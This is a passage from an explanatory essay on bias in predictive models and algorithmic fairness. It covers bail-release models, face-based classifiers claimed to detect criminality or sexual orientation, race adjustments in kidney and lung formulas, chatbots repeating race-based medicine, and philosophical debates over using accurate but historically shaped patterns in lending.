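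The researchers used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, handled by 268 judges. They defined misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. They estimated that if everyone had been released, 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have committed misconduct. They trained a model to recommend releases without using race. When it released 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges had, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Without adjusting for that potential, the gap was 10.4 points, so the difference in misconduct explained only about a quarter of it.

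Most of the 7.9-point gap came from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The estimates imply that the model would have released about 65% of the White defendants in this group and 49% of the Black ones. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the gap was small and could have been due to chance, so someone who looked only at false positives could have missed the disparity.

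Correcting for the unseen outcomes widened the gap by only 1.2 points compared with using released defendants alone. New York's judges released nearly three quarters of defendants, so most outcomes were known. The correction could be much larger for a bank that approves 30% of its applicants.

The same researchers applied the approach to the judges' own decisions in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). When they compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about two thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants remained. A model trained to copy those judges would therefore have learned a disparity that differences in potential for misconduct do not explain.

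Researchers who can measure such a disparity can also remove it. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), conventional risk scores were 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, partly because the Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. The researchers measured this kind of difference for each input and subtracted it before training. The new scores had no such gap, and their mean squared error was 12.1% lower because the method also corrected for the missing outcomes.

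All of these results depend on defendants being assigned to judges at random. The New York researchers tested this assumption and found that it held after they accounted for the court and the time. The results also require enough lenient judges for the line to be a reliable guide to a release rate of 100%. No data can confirm that extrapolation, because hardly any judge released the people it concerns.

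A more serious limit is that the method corrects for missing outcomes but not biased ones. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the 43.6% reflects policing. Adding more lenient judges would not help, because the people they release would face the same police.

When cases aren't already assigned at random, researchers can sometimes randomise them. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) for trials in which only some cases, chosen at random, come with an AI recommendation. Such a trial can measure exactly whether the recommendations improve the human decisions. For an AI system that decides alone, it can only give a range for how well the system would perform, because the system might release people whom no human released. The method assumes that a defendant's behaviour depends on the decision and not on who or what made it.

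### Better labels and changed rules

The most direct remedy is to use a label closer to the outcome of interest, such as illness instead of hospital costs. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Researchers may need to run an experiment, measure the same condition a second way, or have experts closely examine a sample of the records.

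Automatic checks can suggest where records may be biased. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests one on pictures in which people have outlined an object, such as a patch of skin. The check flags outlines that seem wrong and measures whether they are concentrated in one group of images. It correctly found errors that the researchers had planted in one group. But it works only if the errors look different from the real pattern in the images, so it may miss a mistake that every annotator makes in the same way. The researchers treat its results as signs of possible bias rather than as a measure of it. A small set of carefully made outlines can then be used to confirm a suspected bias.

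A bank can get better labels by approving a random tenth of the applicants it would normally refuse and waiting to see who repays. In the loan example, about 57% of those from group B would repay, compared with 25% of those from group A. The bank would learn that its officers had been turning away good borrowers, especially in B, and it would have repayment records for people like them. However, it would lose money when people default. The method also can't be copied directly in criminal justice, where the people harmed by a mistake have not agreed to the experiment.

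A change of policy can provide similar evidence without an experiment. Suppose that police in the invented city start patrolling both groups' neighbourhoods equally, and group B's rearrest rate falls from 24% to 12%. The old arrest model would still predict 24%, and that error would suggest it had learned a pattern of policing. This conclusion assumes that crime stayed the same, which the arrest records can't show. A survey of residents' experiences as victims of crime would help check that assumption.

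If the pattern had survived the change, the old policy could still have done harm. In the invented example, engineering schools stopped turning women away in 1975, but their former policy still affects who is an engineer today. New data can show that a pattern still exists without showing that its original cause is still present.

### Changing the input

In a counterfactual test, researchers change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes. The hiring audits did this with names, and the dialect studies did it with grammar. Because everything else stays the same, a consistent difference is strong evidence that the model responds to that detail. The test doesn't show why the model responds to it, or which output is closer to the truth.

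A result of no difference is easier to misread, because the score can still be biased. The hospital software did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The bias came from the cost label and reached the score through medical details that the test would have left unchanged.

Researchers must also decide what to hold fixed. If they change an applicant's name from one typical of White Americans to one typical of Black Americans, they can isolate the effect of the name by keeping the school, address and previous employer the same. Changing those details too would come closer to testing how the model treats real applicants, but researchers would have to decide which differences between the two people are due to race. The choice of what to change can greatly affect the results. In Törnberg's tests, changing the name and changing the dialect moved the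 "hireable" ratings in opposite directions.

### Looking for the source

Tracing starts with an output and works back to the training examples that produced it. The clearest test is to remove some examples, train the model again and compare the two versions. If a model calls a group lazy, for instance, researchers could remove all text from before 1950 and see how often it still does. A large drop would be good evidence that the old text was responsible, provided that removing an equal amount of newer text had a much smaller effect, since removing any large part of the data can change a model.

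Retraining a large model without a particular example is very expensive, so researchers often estimate the effect of removing it. One technique, influence functions, uses the slope and curvature of the training penalty to calculate how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly less. These estimates are less reliable for large language models than for simple predictors. Common patterns are also hard to trace this way, because thousands of documents may each contribute a little, and removing any one changes almost nothing.

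When tracing works, it can help separate old facts from old beliefs. A model may associate women with nursing mainly because of census reports or mainly because of editorials about women's proper work, even if its output is the same in both cases. Someone still has to check whether the reports were accurate. The source may also lie outside the first round of training text. For example, the share of women in OLMo 3's stories rose during post-training. Most companies publish neither their training text nor the intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders can change a model's inputs but can't trace its outputs to their source.

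## Have models confirmed old theories about faces and race?

Outsiders who can't trace a model's output to its source can still collect new examples and check whether the result holds. This is especially useful when a model seems to support an old theory that scientists have rejected. In the 19th century, the criminologist Cesare Lombroso taught that people are born criminals and that facial measurements can reveal them. Since 2016, several research teams have reported that software can pick out criminals or gay people from photographs. Doctors long used formulas that adjusted kidney and lung test results for a patient's race.

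When a model predicts accurately from faces, its accuracy alone supports only the claim that photographs of two groups differ in some way that software can detect. Showing that the difference lies in the structure of the face, and not in the camera, the clothes or the expression, takes further evidence. The claim that an old theory explains that structure is stronger still and needs its own evidence.

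### Criminals and company websites

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defended their experiment on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. They labelled 730 of the men as criminals. Of these, 330 were wanted suspects whose photographs the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the photographs of the rest. The other 1,126 photographs came from the internet. The best of four classifiers, a neural network, correctly classified 89.5% of photographs it had not trained on. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for 60.7%.

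On average, the men labelled as criminals had more curved upper lips, eyes slightly closer together, and a 19.6% smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. Wu and Zhang also showed 50 students seven composite faces made from the two groups, and the students' impressions of which faces looked criminal generally agreed with the labels.

Critics replied that the classifier might be detecting smiles, since smiling widens the mouth and flattens the upper lip. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal composites, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed". But they had not controlled for such slight differences in expression. They also said that organizations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminal photographs for their websites, while the criminals' photographs were government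 identity pictures. Firms have a reason to choose pictures in which their employees look friendly.

Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out errors of this kind. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the classifier had found a real difference. It had, but the test can't show what the difference was. Random labels break the label's link to the source of the photograph as well as to the face, so a classifier that detected only website portraits would have failed in the same way. Wu and Zhang also added visible noise to hide any traces of particular cameras, and the network still scored 76.9%, but noise doesn't remove a relaxed expression.

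Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how misleading such a result can be. They trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from an unrelated collection of face photographs, and it was right 95.9% of the time. They then ran it on 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. It labelled 63% of these people as criminals. The classifier had learned differences between the first two collections that were useless for classifying anyone else.

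A later study reported 97% accuracy using mugshots and five other collections of photographs. All the mugshots were digital copies of printed pictures, made with the same model of camera, and none of the other photographs were. One of the study's authors told Bowyer and colleagues that the team had agreed to retract it.

A fairer test would compare people from the same source. Bowyer and colleagues suggest using identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or similar-looking people from the same group photograph. They also describe an experiment in which people looked at photographs from a single source and guessed who had a conviction slightly better than chance. A weak signal may therefore exist, but it would not prove Lombroso right. If judges and juries are quicker to convict people who look threatening, a model trained on convictions will learn that prejudice.

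The label "criminal" also changes as laws change. Marital rape became a crime in the American states between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. The same man could have committed the same act before and after the change, and only the later act would have made him a criminal, with no corresponding change in his face. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to treat convictions as the truth. They also expected their model's accuracy to fall if they could compare men of the same social class.

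### Dating photographs and sexual orientation

The evidence on sexual orientation is stronger because other researchers have reproduced the main result with new photographs. In the original 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used 35,326 pictures of white Americans from a dating website. They ran each picture through a network built to recognize the same person in different photographs, then trained a simple classifier on the numbers the network produced.

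The classifier's score is the share of pairs, each with one gay and one straight person, in which it gives the gay person the higher probability of being gay, so guessing scores 50%. With one photograph of each person, it scored 81% for men and 71% for women. With five photographs, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women.

Despite the 91% figure, more than half of the men whom the software picks out as gay may be straight. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men whom the classifier ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay, far more than the seven expected in a random sample of 100, and the other 53 would be straight.

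On average, gay men in the sample had narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians had larger jaws than straight women. Wang and Kosinski linked these differences to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, and that gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people. When one woman in a pair was a lesbian and the other was straight, guessing from eyeshadow alone identified the lesbian 63% of the time. Seven yes-or-no questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, close to the classifier's 71%. A woman's height,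 which she can't change, gave only 51%.

They also argued that camera angle could produce the apparent differences in bone structure. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, their average faces will differ from those of gay men and lesbians in much the way Wang and Kosinski reported.

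Kosinski and Wang replied that their network's original task had trained it to ignore passing details such as lighting and pose. They also reported that the classifier was over 70% accurate for men using only the outline of the face, and that it worked on Facebook pictures. The Facebook test is a weak answer to the objection, because people choose how they look on Facebook too. The outline is better evidence because a jaw's shape is harder to change than a hairstyle, although the camera angle can change how the jaw looks.

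Two replications then tested the result with independent photographs. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) used 20,910 pictures from dating websites, showing people of several races and from many countries. *Where Do We Come From?* (Dawei Wang, 2022) followed the original procedure on new dating photographs. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Method | Men | Women |
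|---|---|---|
| Human judges in the original study | 61% | 54% |
| Original classifier, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Leuner, similar classifier | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, positions of facial features only | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner, pictures blurred to 25 squares of colour | 63% | 72% |
| Dawei Wang, original procedure | 66% | 70% |

The signal in dating photographs is therefore real, but the evidence that it lies in facial structure is weaker. In Leuner's data, the outline of the face was among the least informative predictors, although it had been among the best in the original study. Blurred pictures, which show almost no facial detail, were about as informative as the positions of the facial features.

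Dawei Wang covered the middle of each photograph with larger and larger rectangles. Even when only a border containing 3.3% of the picture remained, the classifier still predicted sexual orientation better than chance. Gay men's photographs were brighter than straight men's in both the face and the background, so differences in skin are not needed to explain the brightness. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), the published article on this research, reports that a picture's average brightness in red, green and blue was enough to do better than chance.

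This evidence doesn't rule out a role for facial structure. Leuner compared gay and straight men with equal rates of facial hair, and then with equal rates of glasses, and the classifier still scored about 67%. No measure of head angle was strongly related to sexual orientation. Many small differences in presentation could together account for the classifier's accuracy, or facial structure could account for part of it. To find out, researchers would need photographs of gay and straight people taken with the same camera, lighting and pose, and without make-up. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which people guessed no better than chance from controlled photographs, but software may detect differences that people miss.

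Kosinski and Wang accept that the agreement between their findings and the hormone theory "does not prove that theory", yet they also give this agreement as a reason to trust the classifier. The theory and the classifier can't each support the other without independent evidence, such as prenatal hormone measurements that predict both facial shape and orientation. Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy does not depend on the theory, because software that recognizes a style of photograph can still expose someone.

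### Photographs that predict pay

More recent work has studied personality rather than orientation. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used software to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness, from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business-school graduates. The estimates predicted graduates' school rank, pay, seniority and later promotions. According to the paper's 2026 version, they predicted about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did, and were only weakly related to test scores.

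This shows that the photographs carry information about careers, but it doesn't show that the software measured personality. People choose their own LinkedIn photographs, and some pay for a professional portrait. Employers also react to faces. In Chicago Booth's *Why reading faces is a dangerous game*, Todorov, one of the critics of the orientation study, writes that competent-looking chief executives are more likely to get high pay although they aren't necessarily better at the job. A model could therefore predict salary accurately from a photograph because it predicts employers' prejudice, and its output would repeat their false belief about ability.

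Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary* reports that Guenzel and colleagues considered biology, including genes and hormones, as well as how other people see someone and how people present themselves. Critics object to the software. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, it comes from a 2020 paper on a list of about two dozen "ML-laundered" works, meaning old pseudoscience that machine learning has made respectable.

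A better test would compare the software's estimates with personality tests and with the opinions of people who know the graduates well. It would also use standardized photographs. In an experiment that Todorov describes in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, people guessing whether someone was rich were right 57% of the time with pictures from dating sites, but only 51.5% of the time with standardized ones.

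### A multiplier for kidneys

Medical formulas offer a clearer test than faces because doctors can often measure what a formula estimates. For example, doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. They can measure GFR by following a tracer substance through the body, but this is slow and expensive, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

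The formula is a small predictive model fitted to measured GFR. Researchers developed a widely used version, published in 2009, using data from 8,254 people and checked it on 3,896 others, according to *Kidney function estimation equations*. Its inputs were creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was Black. It multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159 because Black participants had a higher measured GFR, on average, than others with the same creatinine. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but muscle was not an input to the formula.

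The multiplier could delay when Black patients start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant. American patients can start when their GFR falls to about 20. If the formula gives 18 without the multiplier, a White patient qualifies, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine gets 20.9 and does not. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021) found that leaving out the multiplier shortened the median time to reach this threshold by 1.9 years in a group of Black patients with kidney disease.

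Whether the multiplier made the estimates more accurate is harder to settle. The same 2021 study found that estimates with it were further from patients' measured GFR, especially near the transplant threshold. An earlier study of the same group had found the opposite. The earlier study compared patients with similar estimates, while the 2021 study compared patients with similar measured GFR, and this choice can change the result. Any imperfect formula tends to overestimate GFR among patients whose measured GFR is very low, so a multiplier that raises the estimates further will perform badly there even if it helps elsewhere.

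In 2020, two American kidney organizations set up a task force to decide whether to remove race from estimates of kidney function. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), some doctors thought that removing it would be an unscientific concession to campaigners. Others thought it had been unscientific to use a yes-or-no category for race, which ignores both genetic ancestry and social conditions. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* adds practical worries about how to classify people of mixed race and how to set drug doses.

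The task force recommended a formula that researchers had refitted without race, which is different from deleting the multiplier. Suppose, at some level of creatinine, measured GFR averages 70 among Black participants and 60 among others. Deleting the multiplier gives everyone 60, so the estimate is 10 too low for Black patients. Refitting the formula to equal numbers of both groups gives everyone 65, which is 5 too low for Black patients and 5 too high for the rest. A low estimate can bring a patient to a transplant centre sooner but can also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys remove.

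American transplant programs had to use the new formula from July 2022. The effect elsewhere seems small. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) compared the old and new formulas in 21,617 residents of Amsterdam. The new formula gave lower estimates of kidney function for people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and marginally higher ones for other groups. It modestly increased kidney disease diagnoses among people of African ancestry, but the two formulas agreed on nearly all diagnoses.

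If the multiplier was standing in for muscle, the best replacement is a test that depends less on muscle, such as a blood test for the protein cystatin C. Newer formulas can use cystatin C alone or together with creatinine. This test also avoids assuming that "Black" means the same thing everywhere. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025), the Black participants behind the American formulas were African Americans, while a European group recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. A multiplier estimated in one of these populations may be wrong in another.

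### What counts as a normal lung

A spirometer directly measures how much air a person can blow out, so doctors did not need to estimate the patient's lung function. The disputed number is the "normal" value they compare the measurement with.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) traces the use of race in spirometry to 19th-century efforts to support the idea of Black inferiority. But the modern difference comes from large samples. Researchers fitted the 2012 reference formulas to data from 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no smoking or breathing problems. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) summarizes the difference: after accounting for age, sex and height, Black people's lung function is 12% to 15% lower than White people's. The measurements therefore show a real pattern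 that can't be explained entirely as the repetition of an old theory.

The 2012 formulas treated the lower average as normal for Black patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that the normal value is 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height, and that a doctor considers anything below 80% of normal a sign of disease. A Black man who blows 3.0 litres is at 86% of normal, so his result counts as healthy. He would be at 75% by the White standard and would need further tests.

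But a group's average isn't necessarily healthy. If pollution, poor childhood nutrition or bad housing had reduced the lung function of many Black participants, the formula would have counted the damage as normal. This would be historical bias, even though the participants had no symptoms. *Lung Function Trajectory* cites studies in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality whatever a patient's race. Adjusting for race did not improve predictions of illness, and it may have led doctors to miss emphysema in Black patients.

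These findings are better evidence for removing race than the racist history of the practice is, because they test how well the numbers serve their purpose. They don't show why the averages differ. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that genetic ancestry and the environment both contribute to differences between populations, and that race is not a substitute for ancestry. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) call for high-quality studies of more diverse populations to find causes that doctors could address.

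In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single formula for everyone. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that researchers produced it by refitting the model to the same people's data without race and giving more weight to under-represented groups. In the invented example, the shared normal value might be 3.8 litres. The Black man who blows 3.0 litres now gets 79% and needs further tests, while a White man who blows 3.1 litres rises from 78% to 82% and no longer needs them.

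Some patients in both groups could therefore get a worse decision than before. Cooper and Stanojevic argue that doctors should reconsider their fixed cut-offs, since every reference formula has limits. A patient just below a cut-off hardly differs from one just above it, and X-rays, symptoms and earlier results may be better evidence of whether either is ill.

### Chatbots and debunked medicine

The kidney and lung formulas stayed in medical textbooks and articles for years, often with explanations about racial differences in the body. Chatbots learn from such text. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial models on eight scenarios. They drew their questions from discussions among four physicians and from earlier research on medical trainees' false beliefs about race. All four models repeated debunked claims, according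 to a summary in *Same child, different risk* (2026), a study of how chatbots explain childhood obesity.

Wrong answers to such questions can have different causes. A chatbot that recommends the 2009 kidney formula to a doctor may have learned from outdated text, since that formula was standard until 2021. One that says Black people have thicker skin is repeating a belief that was never true. Training on more recent medical text should help with the outdated formula, but it may do less for the false belief, because even articles that debunk the belief have to mention it.

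A chatbot can also match what doctors do and still be wrong about patients. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, note that doctors undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients', probably because they underestimate it. A model that recommended weaker painkillers for Black patients could accurately predict what doctors would prescribe, but its advice would be bad because these patients' pain is no less severe.

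In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also found this kind of pattern when they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 real patient cases. The models tended to predict higher costs, longer hospital stays and better survival for White patients. They say this mirrors real inequalities in health care. A correct forecast of spending would not show who needs more care, which was also the problem with the hospital software that used cost in place of need.

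All of these models are now old, so the results can't show how the chatbots of late 2026 answer. *Same child, different risk* still describes leading commercial models as reproducing demographic biases and sometimes amplifying them, but part of its evidence is the 2023 study. The kidney formula is a simple way to check any newer model, because the recommended answer changed on a known date. A tester could ask for a patient's kidney function without mentioning the formula's history, and see whether the model asks about race. The tester could also ask separately why the old formula included race, and see whether the model presents the muscle explanation as a fact.

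Made-up patients are harder to judge, because some diseases really are more common in some groups. Yang and colleagues found that the models linked certain diseases with certain races when generating patients' backgrounds. Such a link can be accurate, exaggerated or false. As with occupations, researchers can check by comparing the made-up patients with official figures, but it is easy to choose the wrong figure.

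Suppose that a disease is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, and that Black people are 13% of the population. Their share of the patients should be

(0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87 × 1) = 0.31, or 31%.

A chatbot that made 90% of its patients with this disease Black would correctly show that the disease is more common among Black people, but would greatly exaggerate the difference. Medical students who learned from its cases might not consider the disease in a White patient with the same symptoms, even though more than two thirds of real patients would not be Black.

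## Can it be wrong to use a pattern that is real?

Even if a chatbot's made-up patients matched the official figures exactly, people could still disagree about how a doctor should use those figures. Banks, courts and employers face the same problem. An accurate pattern can be the result of an injustice, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that makes it wrong to use.

Their arguments are easiest to compare on one invented case. A lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. For decades, banks refused mortgages to the parents and grandparents of people in B, so fewer people in B have large savings today. The lender's records are complete and correct.

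| Savings | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Share who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 400 | 5% in both groups |
| Small | 200 | 600 | 20% in both groups |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8% in A, 14% in B |

The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 10%. If it decides based on savings, it lends to 800 people in A and 400 in B.

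### The case for accuracy

The argument for lending this way is that everyone should face the same standard, the risk of default, and that the fairest way to apply it is to use the best available estimate of each person's risk. Ignoring a real predictor of default makes the estimates worse, so the lender will refuse some people who would have repaid and approve others who will default.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend this view in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* and show that leaving out a predictor can hurt the people the omission was meant to protect. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, did not use gender. In Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with the same score. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five, so a judge who relied on the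 scores would detain some women while releasing more dangerous men.

Something similar happens if the lender ignores savings because they differ so much between the groups. It then knows only that 11% of its applicants default. This is above its limit, so it lends to nobody, and the 400 people in B with large savings lose their loans.

Suppose instead that a rule requires the lender to approve equal numbers from each group. To keep the total at 1,200, it approves 600 people from each, refusing 200 in A with large savings and accepting 200 in B with small savings. Defaults rise from 60 to 90, and the lender's profit falls from $600,000 to $300,000. Of B's 200 additional borrowers, 160 repay and 40 default, so whether B is worse off depends on how much a loan helps people and how much a default harms them.

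Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar drawback in the Broward County data. If a court detained everyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending, Black and White defendants would have different false positive rates. The least harmful way to equalize the rates would be to use cut-offs of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The court would then detain some people below the 25% cut-off and release others above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the released defendants' own communities would probably suffer most of the resulting crime. They also equalized the rates by deliberately making Black defendants' scores less precise, but the rates matched only when those scores were barely better than chance.

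A longer paper with the same title, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), extends the argument to college admissions, where common fairness rules can produce a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than a policy aimed directly at those two goals would. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also cite research in which adding race to age and body mass index made estimates of diabetes risk more precise. The dispute over the kidney multiplier shows that such a claim needs checking for each disease.

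None of this proves that every lender should use a single cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. The right cut-off also depends on whose gains and losses count, and the lender's limit of 10% counts only its own. Suppose that a repaid loan is worth $3,000 to the borrower and a default costs the borrower $3,000. The combined gain is then $4,000 and the combined loss $12,000, so the break-even risk is

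4,000 / (4,000 + 12,000) = 25%.

Everyone with small savings now qualifies, although the data and the predictions have not changed. The lender would lose money on these loans, so somebody would have to subsidize them.

### Coins and rooms

ProPublica objected to COMPAS because its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses an imaginary game to argue that such differences do not in themselves make a prediction unfair.

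Everyone in the game gets a random coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 50%. No method could do better, and the predictor ignores which room a person is in. Room A happens to have 12 people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

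| Result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B because room A's coins are easier to predict. The rooms have the same base rate, and nobody has treated anyone unfairly. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration, which it meets because a 60% label means a 60% chance in either room.

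One example is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but Hedden acknowledges that it doesn't show unequal error rates are harmless in lending. The rooms in the example have no history and don't affect people's coins, whereas belonging to group B has affected people's savings. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the coin example does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the rejected criteria may be necessary for those systems. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts even calibration, the criterion that the example did not rule out, because in ordinary hiring we do not think that a lack of calibration makes a decision unfairly biased.

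Calibration is not enough. If the lender knew only which group people belonged to, it would give everyone in A a risk score of 8% and everyone in B a risk score of 14%. These scores are calibrated by group, but the lender would refuse everyone in B, including the 400 people whose real risk is 5%. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of scoring to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

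For the lender that does look at savings, Hedden's view suggests that the predictions may be fair even though the society that produced them is not. The remedy might then be reparations, a tax change or a different cut-off, without changing the predictions. Hedden compares this to a city that worries about how a congestion charge affects poor drivers. The city can keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax. But if nobody offers group B such a remedy, the lender still has to decide how to treat its current applicants.

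### Making an old wrong worse

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that the history gives the lender a reason to act differently. She focuses on historical bias, which better measurement cannot correct because the data are already accurate.

Hellman's argument, applied to the lender, starts from the fact that many people in B have small savings because of an injustice. A lender that refuses them for having small savings bases its decision on an effect of that injustice. It also adds to the harm, because people whose families could not build wealth lose another chance to build it. Hellman calls this compounding the injustice and holds that it counts against the refusal, even though the lender had no part in the original wrong.

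A woman whose partner has abused her is more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer with accurate figures would charge her more, adding a financial burden to the harm she has already suffered. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge her the ordinary price and spread the cost over all its customers, though an insurer that did this alone might lose business to its competitors.

Other reasons can outweigh this one. For instance, a person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner became abusive because of abuse he suffered. In lending, Hellman accepts that the principle may help only applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off. An applicant with an 11% risk would cost the lender $100 on average, and one with a 20% risk would cost $1,000. The principle could plausibly justify accepting the $100 loss but not the $1,000 loss.

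Choosing different inputs may not avoid the problem. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because employers have discriminated against Black applicants, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination could have affected these too, since low pay makes it harder to pay bills or marry, and the stress of discrimination can damage health.

The principle conflicts with holding everyone to one standard. For example, two applicants might have small savings and a 20% risk, one from B and one from A whose family lost its money in a flood. Only the applicant from B has suffered an injustice, so only that applicant benefits from the principle. Hellman leaves open whether misfortune should also count. If it should, the two applicants might deserve the same leniency, but the lender would have to consider why each applicant is poor.

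Refusing a loan may also not always make the old wrong worse. A borrower who defaults may lose their savings and find it harder to borrow again. For people with a 20% risk of default, the lender would have to weigh the harm to the one in five who default against the benefit to the four who repay.

### What the records cannot settle

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many of these disagreements to unstated assumptions. They distinguish between the quality a decision-maker cares about and the record that stands in for it. For example, a college may care about an applicant's potential, but it sees only exam results.

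One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely reflect the real quality. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have about the same real qualities, so a gap in the records must come from something else. Friedler and colleagues proved that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. Treating people with similar records similarly is fair if the records are reliable, while giving groups similar results avoids discrimination if the groups are equal. But if the groups really differ, equalizing their results disadvantages the group that does better at the task.

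More data of the same kind cannot show which assumption is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains this with arrests, since nobody can observe how many people in each group reoffend. The rearrest rates of 12% and 24% in the earlier example came from unequal policing, but they would look the same if one group had committed twice as many crimes. Both assumptions can also be wrong, if the groups do differ but the records exaggerate the difference.

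The lender's records are accurate, so the "what you see is what you get" assumption holds for repayment. But Friedler and colleagues also describe a version of "we're all equal" in which the groups do differ, but decisions should treat them as if they didn't because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. Repayment records can't confirm or refute this view, because it is about what the lender ought to consider. A bank that has to return its depositors' money has good reason to look at people's current ability to repay, but a public fund set up to repair the damage from the old refusals might reasonably consider how applicants would have done with the same start in life.

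### Believing a statistic about a person

These arguments all concern what the lender does. Philosophers also disagree about whether it can be wrong merely to believe something about a person because of a statistic.

In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) describes a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted in 1995 at the Cosmos Club, a social club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman there handed him her coat ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black men, so her guess that he was an attendant fit the base rates. It was still a poor guess, because the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not.

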